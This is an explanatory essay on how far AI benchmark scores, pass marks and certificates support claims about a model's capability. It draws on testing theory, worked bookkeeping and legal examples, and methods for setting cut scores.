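# What benchmark scores can certify about an AI model: pass marks, test designers and graders

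## What a benchmark score, a pass mark and a certificate are

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with rules for running a model on them and scoring the results. It is one common way of evaluating what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators consult capability evaluations when deciding whether a system is safe to deploy, and that companies consult them to find out whether it can take over particular tasks.

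Once a score carries that kind of weight, it begins to work like an exam result. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) describes benchmarks as institutionalized devices for examination and selection, and argues that researchers have paid more attention to comparing models quickly than to asking how far the scores can be trusted. When a person passes an exam, an examining board backs the result, and someone has set the pass mark and appointed the examiners. People may say that a model "passed" a benchmark even when its score has none of this behind it.

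### From answers to a score

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in *Measuring what Matters*. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. One of their examples is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the stored one. Testing specialists call such a phenomenon a construct.

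It helps to divide a benchmark into five parts. The items are the individual questions or tasks. The answer key holds whatever the designers declare correct, which may be a list of answers, a set of software tests or a rubric (written criteria for judging open-ended work). The harness is the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory during the test. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an answer is good enough. The last part is the rule that combines all the verdicts into one number.

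A hypothetical bookkeeping test has 100 items. Eighty are multiple choice, and twenty ask for a short written answer, such as why two ledgers don't match. The harness sends each item to the model with the same instructions and passes the reply to a grader. For the multiple-choice items, the grader is a few lines of code that compare the model's letter with the key. For the written items, it is an LLM judge, a second language model that checks the answer against a rubric. The code accepts 62 of the 80 multiple-choice answers, and the judge accepts 10 of the 20 written ones. Each accepted answer earns one point, so the score is 72.

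Each part affects that number, as three ordinary cases show. If the harness had cut off long replies, and four of the correct answers had come at the end of long replies, the same model would have scored 68. If the key is wrong on two items that the model answered correctly, the score is still 72, because answers are marked against the key. If the designers had given the written answers half the marks, the same hundred verdicts would have produced a score of 63.75.

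Benchmarks differ in how they are scored and where their items come from. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of their scoring, 17.1% used an LLM judge and 13.0% used human ratings. New items written by hand appeared in 43.3% of the benchmarks, while 42.6% reused data from older benchmarks, 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources, and 31.2% had a language model generate some items (many did several of these). The articles reviewed date from 2018 to 2024, and automated grading has probably spread since. In *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science writes that the grader in automated evaluations is often an LLM.

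### Three statements about the same result

A benchmark score, such as "the model answered 72 of 100 items correctly", reports the result of one test run. It applies only to the model version, harness and items used in that run. Whoever ran the test is responsible for the score's accuracy, and can support it fairly easily by keeping the transcripts and letting someone else repeat the run.

Even this statement can be read in two ways. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, which introduces statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider set of similar questions). As a measure of generalized accuracy, 72 is only an estimate. If the 100 items were a random draw from all similar bookkeeping questions, the standard error would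 be √(0.72 × 0.28 / 100), or about 4.5 points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 63 to 81. NIST points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Saying that a model "passed" implies a pass mark, which testing specialists call a cut score. Ohio University's *Assessment Glossary*, which reproduces definitions from the National Council on Measurement in Education, describes it as a point on the scale at or above which people report, interpret or act on scores differently. If the pass mark is 70, "passed" gives less information about the model than the score itself, since a reader cannot tell a 70 from a 99. It does add that someone has decided 70 is enough for some purpose.

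Zieky and Perie write in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that there is no "true" cut score, or pass mark, that even a perfect panel could discover. In their procedure, people who know the subject propose a provisional mark, and policymakers with the authority to set the final one may change it. A higher mark passes fewer candidates who deserve to fail but fails more who deserve to pass. For a pilot's licence, passing someone who deserves to fail is clearly the worse mistake, but for most academic tests, Zieky and Perie write, the choice is a matter of values. The body that adopted the pass mark, rather than the people who ran the test, is therefore responsible for the claim that a model passed.

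Whether a candidate passes also depends on the rule for combining results. Zieky and Perie call scoring compensatory when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, and conjunctive when the candidate must pass each area separately. The bookkeeping model got 77.5% on multiple choice and 50% on the written items, so it passes a compensatory test with a pass mark of 70 but fails a conjunctive test that requires 70% in each part. Compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable because it rests on more questions at once, but it makes little sense when one ability cannot substitute for another, as with reading and speaking English.

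"It is competent" is a claim about ledgers the model has never seen, some of them with receipts missing. It needs evidence of construct validity, the degree to which scores support claims about the construct. The glossary defines validity for a specific interpretation and a given use, so evidence that the test picks out models good at textbook questions would not automatically show that it picks out models able to close a company's accounts. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) argues that its scores reflect observed performance rather than underlying competence. The International Network tells evaluators to define the construct in advance and adds that this limits the claims they can make, but its guidance does not cover the interpretation of results. Whoever calls the model competent therefore has to justify the claim, and that may be a journalist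 or a sales department that had no part in the test.

A benchmark score is easily mistaken for a certificate when the questions come from a human qualification. *JFinBench* (2026) tests models on questions from recent Japanese certification exams in finance. Working without tools at maximum reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 73.7% on the tax exam, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and 96% or more on at least three of the others. Marks like these might put a person on the way to a qualification, but they could certify the model only if someone stated the pass mark and gave a reason to think that a model that can answer exam questions can also look after a client's taxes.

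### What a certificate adds

A certificate is a public assurance that a system meets a stated standard, issued by a body that claims the authority to issue it. *Conformity assessment*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines certification a little more narrowly, as written assurance from an independent body.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission, divides the route to a certificate into steps. Testing determines some characteristic of the object, such as the bookkeeping model's score of 72. Review is a check on whether the testing was suitable and adequate, which here depends on whether the items and the grader were good enough for the purpose. The next step is to decide whether the evidence demonstrates that the object fulfils the requirements, and here the decision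 is that 72 satisfies a requirement of 70. Attestation is the issuing of a statement that the requirements are fulfilled. A developer who posts the 72 under the headline "passes bookkeeping exam" has skipped the review and the decision. ISO/IEC calls a statement by the provider itself a declaration and reserves "certification" for third parties. If the developer hires an outside consultant but controls the consultant's work, the statement is still a declaration.

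A measurement is an input to this process. NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement instrument and accepts that they cannot meet every evaluation objective. The score of 72 stays on the record permanently, whereas an issuer can suspend or withdraw a certificate, and may have to repeat the tests to keep it valid. A certificate also has a scope, so if it covers one version of the model, it gives no assurance about the next.

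A ranking orders models without showing whether any of them is good enough, since the best of ten bad models still comes first. Evidence that is strong enough for a ranking may therefore be too weak for a certificate. When a second LLM judge re-graded 128 answers from each model in *JFinBench*, no model's overall score moved by more than 1.7 points and the ranking did not change. That supports the ranking, but with a pass mark of 70, a shift of that size could turn a 71 into a fail. Release gates, the tests a model must pass before its developer releases it, raise a related problem. According to *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026), leaderboard scores alone do not show how often a gate passes a bad model or blocks a good one. Calculating that requires labels showing which models actually meet the criterion.

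Most readers of a certificate want a prediction, such as "This model will get 99% of next month's invoices right." That prediction can turn out false in April while a certificate that the model met a stated standard in March is still correct. ISO/IEC uses separate terms for checking the two kinds of claim. Verification confirms the truth of claims about past events or results already obtained, such as the score of 72. Validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible, such as the claim that the model is "competent".

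### Competence, mandate and independence

The standing to set or apply a standard is what "authority" means in this setting, and it has three bases. Competence is knowing the subject, mandate is being entitled to decide, and independence is having no stake in the result. (ISO/IEC uses "independence" for freedom from another body's control. Its word "impartiality", which means objectivity about the outcome, is closer to the sense meant here.)

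Competence, mandate and independence usually occur together, but an examiner can have some without the others. Suppose a music board appoints a celebrated violinist as an examiner, and one of the candidates is her nephew. She may know better than anyone in the country how well he plays, and she has the board's mandate, but she isn't independent in his case. A passer-by who replaced her would be independent but not competent to judge him. A retired soloist listening through the door might judge the performance perfectly and have nothing to gain from the result, but couldn't award a grade without the board's mandate.

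Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, has rules for cases like the nephew's. An awarding organisation must take all reasonable steps to prevent anyone with a personal interest in the result from carrying out any part of an assessment. If it cannot, another person must scrutinize that part. In its rules on who may investigate malpractice, Ofqual lists appropriate competence and the absence of a personal interest as separate requirements, since a head of school can easily be competent and still have a personal interest. It also asks whether an informed and reasonable observer would conclude that the person had a reason to decide wrongly. The violinist might be scrupulously fair to her nephew, but nobody outside the room could tell, and a certificate is of little use if outsiders cannot trust the result.

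An AI developer's own testing team is in a similar position to the violinist. It often knows the model better than any outsider, but it has an obvious interest in the result. Mandate is harder to identify. ISO/IEC lists government, public authorities, contracts, scheme owners and market acceptance as sources of authority for accreditation bodies, which vouch for certifiers. Of these, market acceptance is probably closest to the standing of a popular AI benchmark, whose results count because people use it.

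### Two kinds of pass mark

A pass mark is norm-referenced when other test-takers' scores determine it. For example, if a candidate must match the median score of 500 working bookkeepers, and that median is 70, the pass mark is 70. A weaker group of bookkeepers would have produced a lower pass mark.

A pass mark is criterion-referenced when it comes from a judgement about what a competent candidate should be able to do. A panel might go through the 100 items, decide that a barely competent bookkeeper would get 70 right, set the pass mark at 70 and keep it there however many candidates failed.

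Zieky and Perie hold that all cut scores ultimately rest on norms, because ideas of what people should do depend on what people can do. For example, no school would require students to run a mile in three minutes. Setting a norm for AI models raises the further problem of choosing the comparison group, which could be people or other models.

### Four questions for any certificate

A company that receives a certificate for the bookkeeping model should be able to get answers to four questions from the body that issued it.

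1. What is the claim? It might be that the model scored 72, that it met a standard of 70, or that it can keep a firm's books. The answer should also name the version of the model and the harness.
2. Where is the line, and why there? The issuer should say who adopted the 70, which of the two kinds of mistake they were more anxious to avoid, and whether they fixed the mark before they saw the score.
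3. Who wrote the test? Its authors chose the items and the key, so it matters whether they know bookkeeping and whether they gain if the model passes.
4. Who graded it? The International Network advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. In this test an LLM judge accepted ten written answers, and the model cleared the pass mark by two points. If the judge was wrong about three of the ten, and made no mistakes in the other direction, the model should have failed.

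## How a score supports a claim about capability

A firm that hands its accounts to the bookkeeping model because it scored 72 is relying on an argument, even if nobody has written it down. The argument uses a hundred test answers to justify a decision about ledgers that weren't in the test. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, recommends stating every inference in such an argument and the assumptions behind it, then judging how plausible they are. Testing specialists call this approach argument-based validity.

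### Four links from the answers to the decision

Kane's inferences are of four kinds: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision.

Scoring converts the model's answers into a number, here 72, on the assumption that the number reflects how good the answers were. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer that tabulates Kane's inferences, lists the kinds of evidence that would support this assumption, including how the designers tested the items' wording and scoring and how they chose and trained the raters. Here the raters are a few lines of code and an LLM judge. The inference fails if the judge accepts wrong explanations because they are fluent, or if the code rejects "Option C" because it accepts only "C". In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues point out that a model that is bad at producing JSON, a data format that benchmarks often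 require, could appear incapable of a wide range of other tasks.

Generalization is the step from accuracy on these 100 items to what NIST calls generalized accuracy. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015) gives Kane's term for the full set of similar items, the "universe of generalisation", and distinguishes it from the wider domain that people usually care about. This step assumes that the 100 items are a fair sample and that there are enough of them. Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, would make that assumption false. Suppose the model had seen 30 of the items with their answers and got all 30 right, but got only 42 of the other 70 right. The best estimate of its accuracy on new items would then be 60%, well below the pass mark of 70%.

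Extrapolation means inferring from a model's performance on exam questions how it will perform on the firm's own ledgers. This assumes that the differences between the two don't matter, and they may matter a great deal. Each exam question comes with the figures needed to answer it, whereas in an office a receipt may be missing.

Adding more questions of the same kind to an exam would not show which capability the model has. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green and equally fits the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if first examined before a certain future date and blue if first examined later. Similarly, 72 correct answers on a bookkeeping exam fit both "can keep books" and "can answer bookkeeping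 questions when someone supplies all the figures", and so would correct answers to another thousand such questions. To find out which description is right, someone has to give the model a ledger with figures missing.

The last inference, from a claim about performance to a decision, depends on costs and alternatives as well as on the model. An error rate of 2% might be tolerable in draft entries but not in the payroll, and the firm may find that checking the model's work takes longer than doing the books by hand. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects to treating this inference as part of validity. He argues that the word has come to cover two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for what people do with it. He has a point, since a firm that finds that checking takes too long has learned nothing new about how well the model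 keeps books. The distinction is also useful when reading a certificate, because the issuer can produce evidence for the first three inferences, but usually only the firm knows what mistakes in its books would cost.

### What evidence benchmark designers offer

Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks gives some idea of how often designers support these inferences. The team searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing for keywords, which left 2,189. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers, matched to papers by field, then read those papers and kept 445. For each paper, one reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about the phenomenon, the tasks, the metric and the claims, and a second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories.

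On generalization, 12.3% of the benchmarks used only data that was easy to get, and 17.1% used some random sampling. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On extrapolation, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in plain English, and 40.7% used constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity.

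Bean and colleagues also report that 31.2% of benchmarks compared their results with a more realistic setting, but this overstates how many did. Their codebook shows that 119 of the entries behind that figure are benchmarks whose tasks the reviewer already considered realistic. Only 23 entries, about one in twenty of all the benchmarks reviewed, record a comparison with results from a more realistic setting, such as one between scores on medical exam questions and results from helping doctors in practice.

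The percentages are less exact than they look. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On whether a paper explicitly defined the phenomenon it was measuring, agreement was 0.073, barely above chance. The review's figure for that question is 78.2%, but Bean and colleagues wrote in an article for general readers that about half of the papers gave no clear definition. Agreement was also poor on how designers had sampled their items (0.122) and how realistic the tasks were (0.146). It was better (0.447) on whether a paper compared its results with a realistic setting, and the count there was only 23, so it would take a lot of miscoding to change the conclusion. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it provides little evidence about the tests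 that frontier developers now run on their own models.

### Three accounts of measuring a capability

The reviewers classed 47.8% of the definitions they did find as contested. One example is "harmlessness", and more careful sampling of items seems unlikely to settle its definition.

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain when a test needs construct validation. If a tester only wants to predict some outcome, a correlation with that outcome is enough. If the items come from a defined set of tasks and only that set matters, careful sampling is enough. Construct validation is needed when no single outcome or set of tasks fully defines the quality being tested.

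Cronbach and Meehl illustrate construct validity with an imaginary test of proneness to anxiety. Scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed a psychology exam. The test may measure anxiety, or it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students might sweat more over exams. Further studies find correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly people think under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Correlations with social class and career aims are negligible, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The theory of anxiety predicts a web of such relations, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, and the test measures anxiety to the extent that its scores fit that network.

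Samuel Messick, and later Kane, moved the emphasis from the construct to the claim. For them, validation means checking whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. Denny Borsboom's account is the strictest, requiring that the attribute exists and that differences in it cause differences in the scores.

Each account calls for a different way of evaluating the bookkeeping model. A follower of Cronbach and Meehl would give many models the bookkeeping test along with tests of arithmetic, tax law and poetry, and check which scores rise and fall together. A follower of Kane would ask which ledgers the firm has in mind. A follower of Borsboom would look inside the model for whatever produces good bookkeeping.

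Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that the 1955 account suits language models best. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble it. Researchers who study the internals of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling where Paris is or adding numbers. He objects that Messick and Kane concentrate on what follows from a score and give little help in working out what "reasoning" means. Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network to support them.

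Freiesleben proposes instead that the designer start from the best available theory, and he suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities. This theory treats reasoning as a weighted combination of narrower tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism. The designer builds a benchmark for each task, combines the scores, and checks across many models that reasoning scores correlate with working memory scores, as the theory predicts, and not with emotional intelligence scores. If a model does extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, either the test or the theory is at fault, and the data alone can't settle which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first.

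Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have themselves used nomological networks to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben answers that it is easy to run the same model on dozens of benchmarks, whereas getting the same people to sit dozens of tests is difficult.

A network of correlations can also match theory and still mislead. In an experiment that Reynolds describes, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave language models questionnaires designed to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people. The scores correlated much as theory predicts, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism. But they did not predict how the models ranked on behavior in matched practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Freiesleben's position is consistent with this result, because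 he also requires a check against outcomes whenever a score stands in for real-world ability. The experiment shows that agreement among tests cannot replace that check.

There is also a good reply on behalf of Messick and Kane, most of which comes from Reynolds. Someone who claims that a model will file a firm's invoices correctly doesn't need a theory of reasoning, because the claim isn't about reasoning. Someone who does claim that the model reasons can use a nomological network as evidence, but the network would not show that the ability survives when a developer connects the model to a database, or that the staff will catch its errors. Kane's approach seems the more natural starting point for a certificate meant for a specific use, and the network becomes necessary once the certificate contains a word like "reasoning".

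### When two sound inferences don't join up

Kane assumes that the inferences form a chain. In practice a developer may publish the benchmark score, a customer may run a trial on something slightly different, and a sales department may put the two together. Reynolds's central principle is that both pieces can be sound while the combination is unsupported. He writes it as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

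Adequate grounds for each of two inferences do not automatically provide adequate grounds for making one after the other. To find out whether two studies can be linked, Reynolds compares the conclusion of the first with the starting point of the second on five points: the system tested, the kind of cases, the operating conditions, the outcome recorded and the period covered. If they differ on any point, linking them requires separate evidence about that difference.

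Suppose that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers following a written procedure catch 99% of the fabricated citations in a research tool's drafts. These scores don't establish that a memo from the tool is almost certainly sound once a lawyer has checked it. The tool might miss a controlling case, meaning a precedent that the court must follow, on 20% of requests. The legal questions never required the model to search for anything, and a lawyer who checks citations may not notice that a case is missing. If lawyers don't notice these omissions, a fifth of the finished memos would be wrong even though both scores are accurate.

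Vendors of legal research tools made a similar leap when they advertised their products as free of hallucination because the tools retrieved material from trusted databases. One promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues (2025), whose results Reynolds reports, tested such tools in a preregistered study. The LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers on more than 60%. Newer versions may do better or worse, but the vendors' reasoning was mistaken whatever the rates, because they inferred what the tools would write from how they had built them and offered no measurements to support the inference.

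Two studies can match on all five points and still give a wrong answer when their results are combined. For example, two systems might each draft 100 memos. The one with the higher benchmark score produces 10 defective memos, 6 with a missing authority and 4 with an invented citation. The other produces 50 defective memos, all with invented citations. Lawyers catch every invented citation but no missing authorities, so they catch 54 of the 60 defective memos, or 90%. Applying that rate to each system would predict that lawyers miss one defective memo from the first and five from the second, but they actually miss six from the first and none from the second.

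The general formula shows where the error came in. Let B be the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the final memo. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. The review study supplies P(Z | D), the chance that a defect survives review averaged over both systems, which is 0.1. The formula needs P(Z | D, B), which is 0.6 for the first system and 0 for the second. The average is a safe substitute only if the benchmark score carries no further information about how well review works.

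Reynolds then works through a longer example with invented results. A group of employment lawyers in Ontario is considering a research assistant built on a model with a high legal-reasoning score. It would draft memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and on how much notice a dismissed employee should get. The lawyers test it on 200 past requests of each kind. For every request, two of them have already listed the authorities that a correct memo must cite. They also repeat the test with irrelevant but similar-looking cases inserted near the top of the search results. They decide in advance that a use passes if the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate of defective final memos is below 3% and no memo contains a citation that doesn't lead to a source. It fails if the lower bound is above 3% or if any such citation remains. Any other result counts as unresolved.

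| Requests | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Confidence bound | Dead citations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | upper 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | upper 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Notice period | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | lower 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | lower 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

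The group can now defend using the assistant for termination clauses, with review, as long as nobody changes the model or the database. The benchmark score contributed nothing to that conclusion. All 400 requests went to the same assistant, so the score never varied and the results cannot show that higher scores go with fewer defects. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local study takes the place of the inference from the benchmark. The score might still have helped the lawyers decide which products to test.

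One could object that Reynolds only repeats Kane, whose framework already requires support for every assumption, including those between inferences. Reynolds agrees, and claims only to have made the gaps easier to find. His full procedure is expensive, and he accepts that a smaller firm could run a lighter study if it accepted a narrower permission.

### Exams written for people

It is also hard to connect a score to a claim about capability when a model takes an exam written for people, such as a bookkeeping exam or the bar exam. Examiners can leave out most of the job because someone who passes a written bookkeeping exam can almost certainly also read a crumpled receipt and remember on Tuesday what a client said on Monday. They test only the skills on which trainees differ. When a model gets the same mark, nobody has established that it has the other abilities, so an excellent exam for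 people may leave out exactly what an employer needs to know about a model.

Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks. He doesn't care whether they can manipulate blocks, but the score may predict something he does care about. If it does, that relationship holds for people and not necessarily for machines. A machine built to arrange blocks would get top marks, but the employer shouldn't hire it on that basis.

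AI researchers have reused the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) as a benchmark. Candidates may not use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. This is fine for testing students, since a student who can solve the problem can presumably handle larger numbers given time. But Bean and colleagues warn that high scores on these problems would not predict a language model's performance on larger numbers, where models have struggled.

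Freiesleben points out that many conditions of validity depend partly on who is taking the test. One is that the test should be independent of the test-taker, but a model's training data may include many items from published psychological tests. If so, a high score may show only that the model has memorized the answers.

People cope with small changes that can disrupt a model's performance, so Bean and colleagues recommend testing models with such changes, for instance by adding digits to a number or changing an unimportant detail. Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose data Reynolds discusses, added irrelevant text to benchmark items. In the median of 32 comparisons, the average score moved by less than one percentage point, but scores on individual items moved by nearly seven points on average. Gains on some items offset losses on others, so an evaluator who looked only at the averages would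 have concluded that the extra text made almost no difference.

Abilities go together in models to some extent, as they do in people. Ilić and Gignac (2024), cited by Reynolds, found across 591 models and 12 tests that a model that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. A good exam result is therefore some evidence of other abilities. But the pattern may not be stable. Krakauer (2026), also cited by Reynolds, analysed four benchmarks and found that a single common factor explained 92% of the variation among models in 2023 and 2024, but 64% once reasoning models had arrived. Krakauer calls the analysis preliminary, and it covers very few benchmarks. Still, anyone who wants to infer office skills from exam marks should probably check the relationship again for each new generation of models.

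### Could a system without the capability pass?

One way to look for a missing premise is to ask whether a candidate without the capability would pass. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) builds a procedure around this question. The evaluator states the claimed capability, identifies the theory behind it, works out what a system would need to have it, and checks whether the test can distinguish such a system from one that gets the same marks in a simpler way. A benchmark fails if a system without the required mechanism can pass, or if the benchmark cannot single out a system that has the mechanism.

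Kalaitzidis tries the procedure on a proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) for AI that would keep learning on its own from experience. They suggest counting the attempts a system needs to learn a new task and comparing that number with human performance. Kalaitzidis objects that a system could do well because its earlier training had prepared it for that kind of task, without learning anything from feedback. He proposes interrupting the feedback during the test. If the system does just as well without it, the good result was not evidence of learning from feedback.

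The same method works on the bookkeeping exam. A program that stored every past paper and looked up the answers would pass any exam that recycled old questions, despite having no competence in bookkeeping. Changing the figures in each question would expose it. A program that had learned which multiple-choice options examiners tend to favour would still pass after that change, but it would fail if the designers asked for written answers instead.

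Such impostors are easy to imagine, and a designer who can think of one that would pass has found a fault worth fixing. The requirement to single out systems that have the right mechanism is much harder to meet, because a test of behaviour would have to reveal what goes on inside the system. This requirement brings Kalaitzidis close to Borsboom's view and to the difficulties that Freiesleben raises about it. Kalaitzidis accepts that his procedure presupposes claims about mechanisms, but "can keep a firm's books" is not such a claim, and most firms would be happy with any mechanism that kept the books correctly. His paper contains an argument and a worked audit but no experiment. He says that he would be refuted by evidence that standard benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as tests designed by his method.

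### Whether prediction is enough

A practical person may think it hardly matters what a test really measures, as long as models with higher scores make fewer mistakes in a firm's accounts. The firm can then use the scores to choose a model.

Cronbach and Meehl write that when a test serves only to predict a particular outcome, its correlation with that outcome and a description of the conditions are an adequate account of its validity. They see no sense in asking for another interpretation when nobody has offered one. Reynolds also accepts that a score can predict a limited outcome without measuring any single capability.

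The prediction still needs evidence from many models. Suppose a firm checks 500 invoices that the bookkeeping model has processed. It now has one benchmark score and one error rate, and this single data point can't show how error rates vary with scores. Checking another 500 invoices would make the error rate more precise but wouldn't add a second data point. To learn whether scores predict errors, the firm would have to test perhaps ten or twenty models on the same invoices.

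A correlation that holds now may also weaken later. Bean and colleagues note that researchers gradually adopt the techniques that happen to suit a popular benchmark. Scores can then rise faster than performance on the work they used to predict.

The outcome may be a poor standard. If the firm compares the benchmark with its accountants' ratings of the model's work, it assumes the accountants are right. Cronbach and Meehl recall that psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because its results agreed with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists believed the test and looked for an explanation of the complaints. The original correlation alone could not have justified that change, because psychologists had used the teachers' judgements as the standard.

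Scores cannot be correlated with outcomes in situations that nobody has observed. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a counsellor who has to forecast a client's behaviour in such a situation and must rely on what psychologists know about anxiety in general. Regulators are often in the same position. Bean and colleagues note that the EU AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks". Some of the harms that worry regulators have never happened, so there are no outcomes to correlate with the scores.

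The objection therefore applies best to a firm that has a definite task and error rates from many models, and poorly to a certificate that calls a model "competent" without specifying the task. A firm that has measured errors on its own invoices may find, like the lawyers in Ontario, that it no longer needs the benchmark to choose among the models it has tested.

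## How pass marks are set and what they then mean

The bookkeeping model scored 72 against a pass mark of 70, but what the firm can conclude from that depends on how 70 was chosen. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) borrow Kane's distinction between a performance standard and a passing score. The performance standard is an idea of the minimum performance adequate for some purpose, such as keeping a small firm's books without supervision. The passing score is a point on the scale of a particular test. Setting a pass mark means translating the standard into a score, and each method of doing this supports a different conclusion about a candidate who passes.

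### Ranks

A pass mark can be based on rank among test-takers. The International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, sets its medal boundaries each year from its contestants' scores. A pass of this kind might show, for example, that a model did better than half of the people who sat the exam in July. How informative that is depends on how well those people are described, and it doesn't show whether any of them could do the job.

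That is a serious drawback for a professional exam. Cizek and colleagues quote the 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American testing profession's code of practice. Under that code, the pass mark for a credentialing test should depend on the knowledge and skills the occupation requires, and nobody should adjust it to regulate how many people pass.

### Judging the items

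William Angoff's 1971 method is probably the best-known way of setting a criterion-referenced pass mark. Each judge imagines a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough, and estimates the probability that this person would answer each item correctly. Suppose a test has four items and the judges settle on probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The borderline candidate's expected score is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.6 out of 4, so the pass mark is 65%. Judges usually work separately, and the organizers average their results. In modified versions, the judges also see data on how real candidates have performed, or discuss and revise their estimates.

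A pass then means that the model scored at least as high as these judges expect a barely competent person to score. The judges assume that this person finds the fourth item harder than the first, but any three correct answers are enough to pass, so a model could pass with the fourth right and the first wrong. This rarely causes trouble with people, because those who can answer the hard questions can usually answer the easy ones too. A panel could try to picture a barely competent model instead, but few judges would know which questions such a model tends to get wrong.

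Estimating a probability for every item is hard work, and Cizek and colleagues write that newer methods aim to make it easier. In the bookmark method, the organizers use earlier candidates' results to order the items from easiest to hardest. Each judge reads through them and places a bookmark at the first item that the borderline candidate would have less than a two-thirds chance of answering correctly. A statistical model then converts the bookmark's position into a score.

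In the simplest of these models, the Rasch model, a candidate of ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

which equals two-thirds when θ = b + ln 2. Judges who held exactly the beliefs in the Angoff example would place the bookmark after the second item, because 0.7 is above two-thirds and 0.6 is below it. The model finds the ability at which someone has a two-thirds chance on that second item, and works out that such a person would score about 2.48 on all four. The pass mark is now 62% rather than 65%, although the judges' opinions haven't changed. The gap comes from having no item between 0.7 and 0.6, so it would shrink on a longer test.

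A bookmark pass supports the claim that a model did as well as someone who has mastered the items up to the bookmark, where mastery means a two-in-three chance of getting an item right. This again relies on an order of difficulty worked out from people. If different items are hard for a model, the items before the bookmark are not the ones it is most likely to get right.

### Judging the candidates

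In the contrasting-groups method, supervisors who have watched bookkeepers at work sort them into competent and not competent, without seeing their test scores. All the bookkeepers take the test, and the organizers set the pass mark at the score that best separates the two groups.

Suppose 100 competent bookkeepers and 100 incompetent ones take a test. A pass mark of 70 would fail 15 of the competent ones and pass 12 of the incompetent ones, for a total of 27 mistakes. A pass mark of 65 would fail 7 and pass 25, for a total of 32. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, 70 is the better choice. If failing a competent bookkeeper is three times as bad as passing an incompetent one, the weighted totals are 57 and 46, and 65 is better. The data show how many mistakes of each kind a pass mark would produce, but somebody still has to decide how much each kind matters.

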